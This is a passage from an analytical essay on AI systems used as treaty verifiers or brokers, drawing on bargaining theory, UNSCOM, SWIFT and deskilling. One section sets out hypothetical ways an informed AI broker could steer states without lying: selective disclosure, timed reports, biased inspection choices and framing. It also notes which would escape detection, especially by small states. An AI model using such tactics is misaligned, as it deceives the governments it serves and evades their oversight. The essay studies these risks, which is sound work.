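The treaty would therefore need a rule on whether the runs could continue until the parties agreed, and either choice would favour one side. If the runs could continue, the laboratory's government would gain by stalling. If they had to stop, the rival could block a lawful project by refusing to agree. Governments might also struggle with the number of questions. If only 1% of 100,000 questions a year were unclear, they would receive 1,000, or about four every working day. They would soon be tempted to let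 the verifier handle the routine ones and decide which were routine.

The verifier would already be making a similar decision whenever it treated a text as clear, because that is also an interpretation. In one of Purushothama and colleagues' scenarios, an artist fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that she was covered, but only 17% of people agreed. A verifier that misread a treaty this firmly would not recognise that there was a question to send back.

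To help identify doubtful cases, the parties could put each question to several models in many wordings and take back every case on which the answers differed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found only low correlations between their three models in which questions produced unstable answers, so several models together should flag more cases than any one of them. They would still miss a mistake that all the models shared.

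Governments could also take back questions of meaning rather than individual cases. They would decide once whether linked runs count together, and the verifier would apply their answer to every laboratory. This would greatly reduce referrals but do less to prevent deadlock, because the parties are least likely to agree on questions where one reading would clearly hurt one of them more than the other.

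## What power comes from seeing every side's secrets?

Even a broker that left all interpretation to governments would learn things about each side that the other did not know. It could use that knowledge to shape their agreements, although it had no power to command either government.

Suppose two states, A and B, have to divide 100 units of water from a shared river. A will accept 40 units or more, and B will accept any deal that gives A no more than 70. Neither knows the other's limit. A mediator that knows both limits can propose any share for A from 40 to 70 and expect both states to agree, so it controls who gets 30 of the 100 units. A mediator that knows neither limit has to guess, and its proposal will fail if it gives A less than 40 or more than 70.

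The informed mediator's power is hard to notice. Suppose A would accept as little as 40 units and B would concede as many as 70. If the mediator gives A 42, A does slightly better than its limit, signs willingly and never learns that B would have conceded more. Both states have given fresh consent to this particular deal, so by that test the mediator is far from ruling them. Its freedom to choose the split comes from neither state knowing the other's limit. If A learned B's limit, it could hold out for 70, and if B learned A's, it could offer only 40. Leaking one limit could therefore shift as many as 30 units.

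*Peace Through Side Payments* (2021) describes an earlier formal model of conflict in which, under suitable conditions, a neutral mediator can also choose from a continuum of proposals that could each secure peace.

### Why rivals miss good deals

A and B could bargain without a mediator, but each would gain by exaggerating its limit. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this problem between a seller and a buyer. The same mathematics fits the two states, with A's limit as the seller's lowest price and B's as the buyer's highest.

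In their setting, each side knows its own limit and treats the other's as a random draw from a continuous range. The two ranges overlap, either side can walk away, and no outsider adds money. Under those conditions, no procedure can both make honesty each side's best policy and produce a deal whenever one would benefit both. The rewards needed to make honesty worthwhile would cost more, on average, than the deals bring in.

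Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the two states name their figures at the same moment and split the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules do better in this case. A's best strategy is to demand two-thirds of its limit plus 25, and B's is to offer at most two-thirds of its limit plus about 8. With limits of 40 and 70, A demands about 52, B offers up to 55, and they settle on about 53. With limits of 45 and 65, A demands 55, B offers at most 52, and the talks fail, although any share from 45 to 65 would have suited both. The states miss every deal in which their limits are less than 25 apart, which is 44% of the deals that would benefit both.

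A broker that could find out the limits for itself would remove the reason to exaggerate and could close all of these deals, though it might choose not to. Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker that controls the only channel for trade, relies on what the parties tell it and maximizes its own profit. It closes a deal only when the limits are at least 50 apart, so A and B, at 30 apart, would get no deal. An AI broker might charge no commission, but its developer could still prefer deals that kept the system in use.

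The theorem assumes that the parties' limits are independent, that the parties are neutral towards risk, and that a party's wealth doesn't affect what it will pay. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the last assumption and found that efficient trade then becomes possible in some cases. Economists still regard the basic obstacle as serious. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, starts from it to study negotiations over several linked issues, including international agreements.

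### When enforcement adds nothing

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that, in its model, a mediator that can only suggest a settlement prevents war as well as an arbitrator that can impose one.

This example applies their formulas to invented numbers. Two states dispute 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. If equally matched states fight, each expects 40 units. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state expects 64 and the weak one 16. A strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength therefore expects 52 from war, so it would reject an equal split of 50 each.

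The mediator privately asks each state how strong it is. If both are weak, it proposes a 50–50 split. If one is strong and the other weak, it proposes 64–36 in the strong state's favor about 69% of the time and 50–50 otherwise. If both are strong, it proposes 50–50 about 43% of the time, and otherwise it quits and they fight. A strong state offered 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The chance that the opponent is weak is five in twelve, so fighting is worth exactly 50 on average, and the state accepts. If it knew its opponent was weak, it would reject 50 and fight, because fighting would be worth 64. The risk that the mediator will quit deters weak states from claiming to be strong.

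War breaks out 14% of the time with this mediator, the same rate as with the best possible arbitrator. If the states exchange honest messages directly, the lowest rate they can achieve is about 21%, because neither can hide its weakness from the other.

Hörner and colleagues assume that the mediator is unbiased, keeps confidences, has no information of its own and can commit to quitting. It is hard to believe that a human peacemaker would keep that last commitment, which would mean walking away after learning enough to prevent a war. The researchers concede that without the commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. A computer program that both governments could inspect might make the commitment believable, but they would then be relying on a machine that sometimes let an avoidable war begin.

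If the mediator could check each state's strength, no state would gain by exaggerating, the mediator would never need to quit, and there would be no war in the example. The mediator could also choose how to divide what is in dispute, because a strong state and a weak one would both accept any split that gives the stronger between 64 and 84 units. That range is 20 units wide, the same amount the war would have destroyed. A more destructive war would widen the range and leave more for an informed mediator to decide. Between nuclear-armed rivals, that could be most of what they are disputing.

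Mediation helps less when the secret is a state's resolve, or how much it would suffer from a war. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved that a mediator who hears only the parties' own claims about these can achieve nothing that direct talks could not. If the mediator will pass on what it hears, each side has the same reason to bluff to the mediator as to its rival. They also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators without outside information made no significant difference to whether a dispute ended.

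### Whose warnings do states believe?

Mediators often urge one side to concede by warning that the other side will otherwise fight. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that neutral mediators have difficulty making such warnings credible.

In Kydd's model, the mediator has its own imperfect information about the rival's resolve. The listener concedes more if the mediator reports that the rival is determined, which makes war less likely, and concedes less if it reports that the rival is bluffing, which raises the risk. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore warn that the rival is determined whatever it knows, and the listener learns nothing from the warning. A mediator that moderately favours the listener would admit when a concession was unnecessary, so the listener can learn from its warnings.

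Kydd compares two warnings. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, had an envoy tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin gave Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, a similar warning about a NATO invasion, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes this to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, though he notes a rival view that Russia and Serbia were no longer aligned and that the threat of invasion was unimportant.

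Mediators may also gain credibility from sources other than bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democracies are more believable mediators because their press is more likely to expose a deception. Menninga (2023) found in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* that balanced mediation made agreements more likely in civil wars between 1989 and 2005. This need not contradict Kydd, since a balanced effort may combine several mediators who favor different sides.

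An AI broker trained only to prevent war would have the same problem as the neutral mediator. A state receiving its warning would suspect that the AI would have given the same warning whatever it knew, so better information would not solve the problem. The state would need some way to check the AI's evidence. Checking it would often reveal the rival's secrets, unless the parties used methods that prove a claim without disclosing the evidence behind it.

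### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid many of them. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts, aerial photographs and listening equipment from governments.

The Iraqi units that concealed weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening to their radios to find weapons would also learn how he was guarded. Time reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply radio scanners, which inspectors at first carried around Iraq in backpacks. In a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, Ritter said that the UN ran the eavesdropping until April 1998, when the United States took control with the approval of UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler. Ritter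 said that by July the system was largely automatic and the Americans could listen from a distance.

When newspapers revealed the operation in January 1999, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave Butler and his American deputy the intercepted information that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its regime. The press also reported, citing sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

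A second, more damaging allegation came in March 1999, when the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* states that the operation was unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate and that UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about it. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowledge of it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said that it had acted only to support UNSCOM, and he would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew.

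Parts of the story remain uncertain. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that press accounts disagreed about which agencies took part and what techniques they used. They also claimed that other countries, notably France and Russia, had used inspectors as spies. According to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), Ekeus went further in 2002 than he had in 1999, publicly accusing the United States and others of manipulating the inspections.

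The dates suggest that the revelations were only part of what ended UNSCOM, although Vest and Madsen blamed them for its end. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors had left in December, all before the revelations. The affair made it much harder to send them back. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

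By then, a panel of experts had advised in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999) that the relationship with intelligence providers "should be one-way only". The panel also wanted the UN to employ more inspectors directly and to be able to draw its own conclusions from overhead images. Keiger (2006) found the same weakness in the inspection of Germany after the First World War. In both Iraq and Germany, the inspectors lacked independent intelligence, which helped the inspected government defy them and dispute their impartiality.

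In Iraq, the state that supplied the equipment gained more from the secrets than the inspectorate did. The same could happen with an AI verifier if one country built its sensors or hosted its computers, much as the United States later obtained financial records from the bank messaging network SWIFT. A log of activity at military data centres would interest a rival's military as well as the treaty's administrators.

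### How an informed AI could steer

An AI broker itself could also use what it knew, without lying. *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (2021) describes control over information as a selling point of earlier software for human mediators. The methods below are hypothetical.

| Method | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Tells A that B has built a missile plant, but omits that the plant is idle | A's own satellites or spies |
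| Timing | Reports A's violation a week before a vote on sanctions | A log of when the AI first had the evidence |
| Choice of whom to inspect | Visits A's sites more often than B's | A count of visits |
| Framing of proposals | Offers A two options, both close to A's limit | Knowledge of B's limit |

Parties could most easily detect bias in how the AI chooses inspections. If it is supposed to pick between two states at random, a split of 28 to 12 or more uneven over 40 visits would happen by chance only about once in 60 times. A milder bias would escape notice, since a split of 22 to 18 or more uneven happens by chance 64% of the time. The AI could also defend uneven visits by saying that the more visited state's sites looked more suspicious, and that state could not test the claim without seeing the data on the other.

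A log would show that an AI delayed reporting a finding but not why, because a careful verifier also waits while it confirms a finding. An omission is harder to catch, since a state has to know the missing fact from another source. Large powers with good intelligence services would sometimes know it, but small states mostly would not, so an AI could mislead them with less risk of being caught.

Framing would be the hardest to detect. When A receives 42 units, it cannot tell whether B would have given up to 45 or up to 70. If A came out barely above its own limit in 20 agreements in a row, it might well become suspicious, but B would have to disclose its past limits to settle the matter. The parties could have auditors open the AI's sealed records after ten years, but the agreements would have been in force all that time.

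None of this requires an AI that seeks power. If developers reward a system for getting agreements signed, it might learn that the state more willing to walk away needs the better offer. It could then favour stubborn governments over accommodating ones in every negotiation, even though nobody intended it.

### The wars it could prevent

The same knowledge could save many lives. Kydd observes that Argentina would presumably not have invaded the Falklands if its rulers had known that Britain would fight. In 1990, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, the American official Robert Gates visited both governments and shared findings from US intelligence and war games that indicated neither would benefit from fighting. Fey and Ramsay treat this as the kind of mediation that can work, because Gates brought information that the two governments did not have.

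They give an example of how much such information can matter. One country makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether war would cost its rival 10 or 50, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 100. A bold demand is worth 10 more to it on average than a cautious one, so it makes the bold demand, and war follows half the time. If a mediator knows the rival's true cost and has no stake in the outcome, it can report that cost truthfully. The country then adjusts its demand, and there is no war.

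Evidence from real conflicts supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Third party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) links mediators' diplomatic knowledge of the disputants to success in reaching peace agreements between 1989 and 2005. The link may partly reflect well-informed mediators choosing conflicts that were easier to settle.

A state could reasonably accept an informed mediator even if it suspected some favouritism, since a poor share of a peaceful settlement can still be better than a war. The states could also try to remove the mediator's discretion by agreeing on a rule in advance. If the mediator always had to propose the midpoint between the two limits, A would receive 55 units, and the mediator would have no say in how the 30 units between the limits were divided. But if the mediator had to rely on what the states told it, A would claim a limit above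 40 and B one below 70, and some deals would fail again. The rule works well only if the mediator can discover the true limits for itself. Fey and Ramsay find it hard to imagine how a mediator could independently learn a government's resolve. An AI that read a cabinet's private messages might manage it, but few governments would grant that access.

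## How did SWIFT, a neutral bank messaging network, become a tool of coercion?

A government can obtain a neutral body's secrets against that body's wishes if it has legal power over the people or machines that hold them. The United States did this to SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based near Brussels. American and European governments later shut the banks of countries they opposed out of SWIFT's network.

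SWIFT carries messages between banks but does not move money. Suppose a Brazilian company owes a Polish supplier $50,000. Its bank sends a SWIFT message to a bank in New York where both companies' banks hold dollar accounts, and the New York bank moves $50,000 from the Brazilian bank's account to the Polish bank's. A government could stop this payment by blocking the message or by forbidding the New York bank to make the transfer. The United States can forbid the transfer without SWIFT's help.

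### A network built to avoid dependence

In the early 1970s, banks sent payment instructions abroad by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a replacement called MARTI and hoped to sell it to other banks. According to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), European banks and other American banks did not want to depend on a competitor's system, so they founded SWIFT in 1973. They put it in Belgium to avoid choosing between New York and London.

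SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Each new member made the network more useful to the others and gave outsiders more reason to join. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission also pushed it to expand, concluding in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its membership. The banks had set out to avoid depending on an American competitor, but they all came to depend on SWIFT, a cooperative.

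### The subpoenas

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused. Its managers compared it to a telephone company and told investigators to ask the banks involved in each transaction. But Lenny Schrank, a former chief executive, later recalled that the request made the managers "begin to think the unthinkable": that the authorities might one day want SWIFT's data.

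After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury decided it could legally compel SWIFT to hand over records, and issued subpoenas. SWIFT found the subpoenas especially hard to resist because it kept a complete copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury used the records to trace terrorist financing, and the programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

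At the end of 2009 SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland and stopped copying messages between European banks to Virginia. American subpoenas no longer reached those messages, so the United States had to negotiate for them with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected one agreement in February 2010 and accepted another, with more safeguards, that July. Moving the servers gave Europeans a say over the data but did not end the programme. Farrell and Newman write that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the United States shared what it found.

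### Iran's banks

In January 2012 an American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran to pay for a nuclear weapons programme. In February a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU, which had its own worries about Iran, banned messaging services to Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and SWIFT cut off as many as 30 institutions. Lazaro Campos, its chief executive at the time, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented" and said the EU's decision had forced SWIFT to act. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear deal took effect.

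In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal. This time the EU wanted Iran to stay connected, and EU law forbade European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. The US Treasury warned that SWIFT itself could face sanctions. That November SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks, including the central bank. It said it was protecting the stability of the financial system and did not mention American law, perhaps because doing so would have meant admitting that it had broken EU law.

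### Russia's banks

Western politicians first discussed disconnecting Russia from SWIFT in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. The head of VTB, a large state-owned bank, said that this would put the countries "on the verge of war". Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS, the same year.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to remove seven Russian banks. It left out Gazprombank and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, because European countries were still paying for Russian oil and gas through them. The EU added Sberbank in June.

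The removals have continued in stages. By September 2025, 93 Russian institutions had lost access and none had regained it, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025). In July 2026 the EU extended its bans, which also prohibit financial messaging, to more than 100 Russian banks in total, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). Many Russian banks evidently still had a connection more than four years into the war. On 23 November 2026 the Commission proposed removing about 60 of them from SWIFT, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

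### Panopticon and chokepoint

Farrell and Newman use SWIFT to explain how states turn networks into weapons. Many global networks grow around a few hubs, which have far more connections than other members. A state with power over a hub can use it to see what others are doing, as the Treasury did with its subpoenas. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. The state can also shut others out of the hub, as the EU did to Iranian and Russian banks. They call this the *chokepoint effect*.

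Under the theory, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that jurisdiction. The EU had jurisdiction over SWIFT from the start, but it has no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office, and its member states must agree unanimously on sanctions. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted against Iran in 2012 without American pressure. The United States has exploited the internet's hubs mostly for surveillance. A large share of the world's data passes through American companies, but the US government had committed itself to an open internet and had few legal means to make those companies cut off other countries.

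The events of 2018 fit the theory less well. Farrell and Newman expected the United States and its allies to be able to use SWIFT as a chokepoint "so long as they agree". That year they disagreed, and SWIFT still removed the Iranian banks. The United States had no jurisdiction over SWIFT's headquarters in Belgium, but it controlled access to dollars, which the banks that owned and ran SWIFT needed. Jurisdiction over something a hub's members cannot do without may therefore be enough for a state to use the hub as a chokepoint.

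### How much did disconnection achieve?

Disconnection reduced Russia's use of the network. The Ukrainian service, which works for a party to the war, reports that Russian users sent 70 million messages in 2022, 55.5% fewer than in 2021, and 18 million in 2024. On those figures, the 2021 total was about 157 million, so traffic fell by roughly 89% in three years.

But they overstate the economic damage. The service adds that domestic Russian transactions almost disappeared from SWIFT, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* reports that much of the traffic on Russia's own system is domestic. When two Moscow banks switch to that system, they can still pay each other without sending messages over SWIFT.

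Russia also found other ways to pay for foreign trade. TASS's *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February* (2026) puts the rouble's share of these payments at 60%, and the share of currencies from countries that Moscow calls unfriendly at 13.1%. According to the Georgetown journal, Russia and China settle at least 90% of their trade in roubles and yuan. These shares don't show how much trade Russia lost or how much more each payment now costs.

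The Commission's figures for the damage are much larger. EU exports to Russia were 66% lower in 2025 than in 2021, and imports from Russia were 83% lower. But these figures don't isolate the effect of the SWIFT disconnection, because the EU had also banned much of this trade, and Western governments had frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted technology exports. The effect of Iran's disconnection in 2012 is hard to isolate too, because the EU's embargo on Iranian oil took effect within months of it.

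A European experiment suggests that other sanctions deterred trade with Iran more than the loss of SWIFT messaging did. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without going through the American payment system. It matched exporters with importers so that no money had to cross the border. If the lack of a payment channel had been the main obstacle, many firms should have used INSTEX, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Firms stayed away largely because the United States could punish them directly for trading with Iran, whichever channel they used.

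Removal from SWIFT probably matters most for dealings with banks in countries that have not joined the sanctions. A Turkish or Indian bank may be free under its own law to pay a Russian one, but without SWIFT both need another secure channel and staff who can operate it. Disconnection adds less for banks already under a full transaction ban, since Western banks could not lawfully pay them anyway. Even so, Iran's negotiators treated reconnection as a top priority before the 2015 deal, according to Farrell and Newman, although the remark they quote from Foreign Minister Javad Zarif is about sanctions in general.

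### The Russian and Chinese alternatives

China's system is growing while Russia's is shrinking slightly, and neither has replaced SWIFT.

| | SWIFT | SPFS | CIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Carries messages between banks | Carries messages between banks | Clears and settles payments in yuan |
| Participants | More than 11,000 | 573 (mid-2026) | 1,791 (end of March 2026) |
| Who can compel it | The EU directly, the United States through the dollar | Russia | China |

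SPFS had 584 participants in 2024 and 579 at the end of 2025, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026), and its traffic fell by 11% in 2025. Russia's central bank attributes the fall in traffic to several large banks temporarily sending their messages through its payment system instead. SPFS had 177 foreign participants from 24 countries in April 2025, according to Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025).

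Western governments have made joining SPFS risky. In 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using the system, and the US Treasury warned foreign banks that it might treat joining as a "red flag". The EU has since banned transactions with banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan on grounds that include connecting to SPFS, according to EUbusiness' *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*. The Bank of Russia says the system also works efficiently only for institutions that already have correspondent relations, meaning accounts or similar arrangements through which they can pay each other.

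China's payment system, CIPS, opened about a decade ago with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants. By the end of 2025 it had 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants, according to operator figures given in *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS* (Zhou, 2026). It handled a record daily average of 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) in March 2026, which FXC Intelligence (2026) links to the conflict over Iran. The average had fallen to 674 billion yuan by May. CIPS still relies on SWIFT to carry messages for a large share of its transactions, and the yuan makes up less than 3% of payments by value on SWIFT, compared with 51% for the dollar. A bank that moved entirely to CIPS would escape American and European jurisdiction, but China could then monitor its payments or cut it off.

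Even partial alternatives weaken the hub. *Introducing a New Paper on 'Weaponized Interdependence'* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) warns that states that overuse their control encourage others to build new networks. Excluding banks through the chokepoint also reduces the information governments can gather through the panopticon. By the Ukrainian figures, Russian banks sent about 139 million fewer messages through SWIFT in 2024 than in 2021, and no Western government can now obtain those messages from SWIFT. Farrell and Newman think American allies could do more to break up the system than Russia or China could, because Europeans are more likely to control important hubs or be able to build credible substitutes.

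### Capturing an AI broker

SWIFT's managers did not seek power over any state. They refused to share data, and they disconnected banks only under pressure. Governments took control because they had power over things SWIFT needed. This suggests they could take control of an AI broker in the same way.

| What the state controls | How this worked on SWIFT | How it might work on an AI broker |
|---|---|---|
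| Servers | American subpoenas reached the copies in Virginia | A court orders the data centre's operator to hand over inspection records |
| Legal seat | EU law obliged a Belgian company to cut off Iranian and Russian banks | The host country forbids the operator to serve a named state |
| Essential supplies | The threat of sanctions in 2018 put access to dollars at risk | A government blocks exports of the chips or software updates that the broker needs |

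Staff create a similar risk, because a government can serve a secret order on an engineer who lives in its territory. A broker could pass every test for hidden goals and still be open to capture by any of these methods, because the order would go to the people who run it. Choosing where to put its servers, staff and legal seat is therefore a separate task from testing the model. If a captured broker came to rule, the state that had captured it would hold the power.

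Capture could also do more harm to an AI verifier than it did to SWIFT. SWIFT passes on banks' messages, but a verifier makes judgements, so a government that secretly changed the model's instructions could affect who was found in breach. Its rival might take years to notice. The Treasury's access to SWIFT stayed secret for more than four years, although it only read records.

The comparison has limits. Commercial banks built SWIFT to save time and money, and they had little reason in 1973 to plan for a struggle between governments. Rival states setting up a verifier would consider the risk of capture from the start, and neither would readily let the other host it. A neutral host would help only in part, as Belgium's role in SWIFT suggests, because the host's politics can change and larger states can pressure it. An agreement between two states would also lack SWIFT's thousands of members.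 If one state discovered that the other had captured the verifier, it could leave, and the agreement would probably collapse before anyone ruled through it. How freely it could leave would depend on what it had already given up.

Exclusion from an AI verifier would also be harder to work around than exclusion from SWIFT. A Russian bank cut off from SWIFT can send the same payment instruction by another route, and the payment is equally valid if the receiving bank accepts it. A state cut off from a verifier could collect its own evidence that it was keeping an agreement, but that evidence would be of little use unless its rival believed it.

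## Why might states become unable to leave?

An agreement that set up an AI verifier would probably let members withdraw, as most arms control treaties do. But a series of steps that each seemed sensible could remove most of that right's value without changing the agreement's text.

Suppose the verifier works well for some years, catching a few violations and raising few false alarms. Finance ministries then ask why they also pay national analysts, who reach the same answers more slowly. Budgets shrink, experienced analysts retire, and few young people replace them. Meanwhile, governments write the verifier's findings into other agreements, for instance by exporting advanced chips only to states it rates as compliant. By then, a state that withdrew could not judge for itself whether its rival was cheating, and it would also lose its chip imports. This sequence is an inference, but there is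 some evidence on each step.

### What leaving would cost

A state's exit cost is what it loses by leaving an arrangement, including whatever it must spend on a replacement. Suppose a state loses 5 units each year it goes without verification, because it has to arm against the worst case. If it could rebuild its own verification capacity in one year, it would lose 5 units by leaving. If rebuilding took eight years, it would lose 40. Whoever controlled the verifier could then impose terms that left the state almost 40 units worse off, and the state would still lose less by staying.

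Those terms could come a little at a time. Over 20 years, a state with an exit cost of 40 would tolerate a burden of almost 2 units a year, while a state with an exit cost of 5 would leave if the burden exceeded 0.25 units a year. A state might never see a burden of that size, such as extra inspections or a slanted reading of one clause, as a reason to leave.

The state could weaken this hold by starting to rebuild before it left. If rebuilding took eight years and it started three years early, it would go unverified for five years and lose 25. The danger is therefore greatest for a state that has to leave suddenly. A controller that noticed the rebuilding would also have reason to press its demands early.

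Relying on the verifier gives one rival power over the other only if their dependence is unequal. When either leaves, both lose the verifier's information about each other, so two states that would each need eight years to rebuild their own monitoring could make equally strong threats to leave. A state that had dismissed its analysts would be in a much weaker position against a rival that had kept them. A third party that controlled the verifier, such as its developer, could put pressure on both.

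### Do people lose skills that a machine takes over?

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The tool highlights possible growths in the bowel on the doctor's screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the tool arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* The researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, but the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist.

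The study's design cannot establish that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. The doctors were still using AI in some other examinations, so they may have got into the habit of waiting for a prompt rather than lost the ability to manage without one.

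A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found neither a lasting gain nor a loss. But the group was small, and the experienced doctors' results are statistically compatible with a fall to about 23%. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed another study that found no loss.

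The evidence that individuals quickly lose skills by using AI is therefore weak and mixed. But even if experts keep their skills, a government can lose those skills when the experts retire and no one has trained successors. Neither study could detect this loss, which takes decades.

### Inspectors without inspections

American and Russian inspectors have had less and less work as arms treaties lapsed. This happened for political reasons, not because a better verifier replaced them, so their experience is evidence only of what happens to skills that a state stops using.

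New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each 18 inspections a year. They suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia then obstructed their return, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing its main limits informally.

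An earlier gap in inspections had done little harm. Inspections stopped when the previous treaty, START, expired in December 2009, according to Federal News Network's *START expiration ends U.S. inspection of Russian nuclear bases* (2010). New START took effect 14 months later. By then American inspectors had trained for months and were "ready to go", their director said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ready to START Inspections*.

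The present gap in inspections has lasted more than six years. In July 2023 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which employs the American inspectors, staged a mock inspection at a missile base in Wyoming, with some of its staff playing the Russians. Gunsauls (2023) reports in *Mighty Ninety, DTRA conduct mock New START inspection* that one of the agency's specialists called inspection "a fragile and perishable skill". The agency was using the exercises partly to pass the skill on as older staff retired.

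Mike Albertson, who took part in the New START negotiations, worries about a "lost generation" of experts in *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (Albertson, 2026). He recalls that many senior negotiators retired soon after the treaty and that the State Department had nobody in mid-career to follow them. He thinks people will always want to lead a delegation, but that staffing one will be hard. The attention to detail this work requires is difficult to write into a manual. In one meeting, tempers rose for 40 minutes because an interpreter had used a wrong word, until one member of the team noticed the mistake.

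In 2025 the State Department began merging its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) reports that current and former officials expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) did not find the new structure concerning but objected to the department's planned staff cuts. The cuts matter more than the structure, because a government can reorganize offices quickly but needs years to train specialists.

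Russia's inspectors have lost the same work, though less is public about them. Kommersant reported that the two governments were holding no arms control dialogue in August 2026, six months after the treaty expired.

### Satellites and AI in place of inspectors

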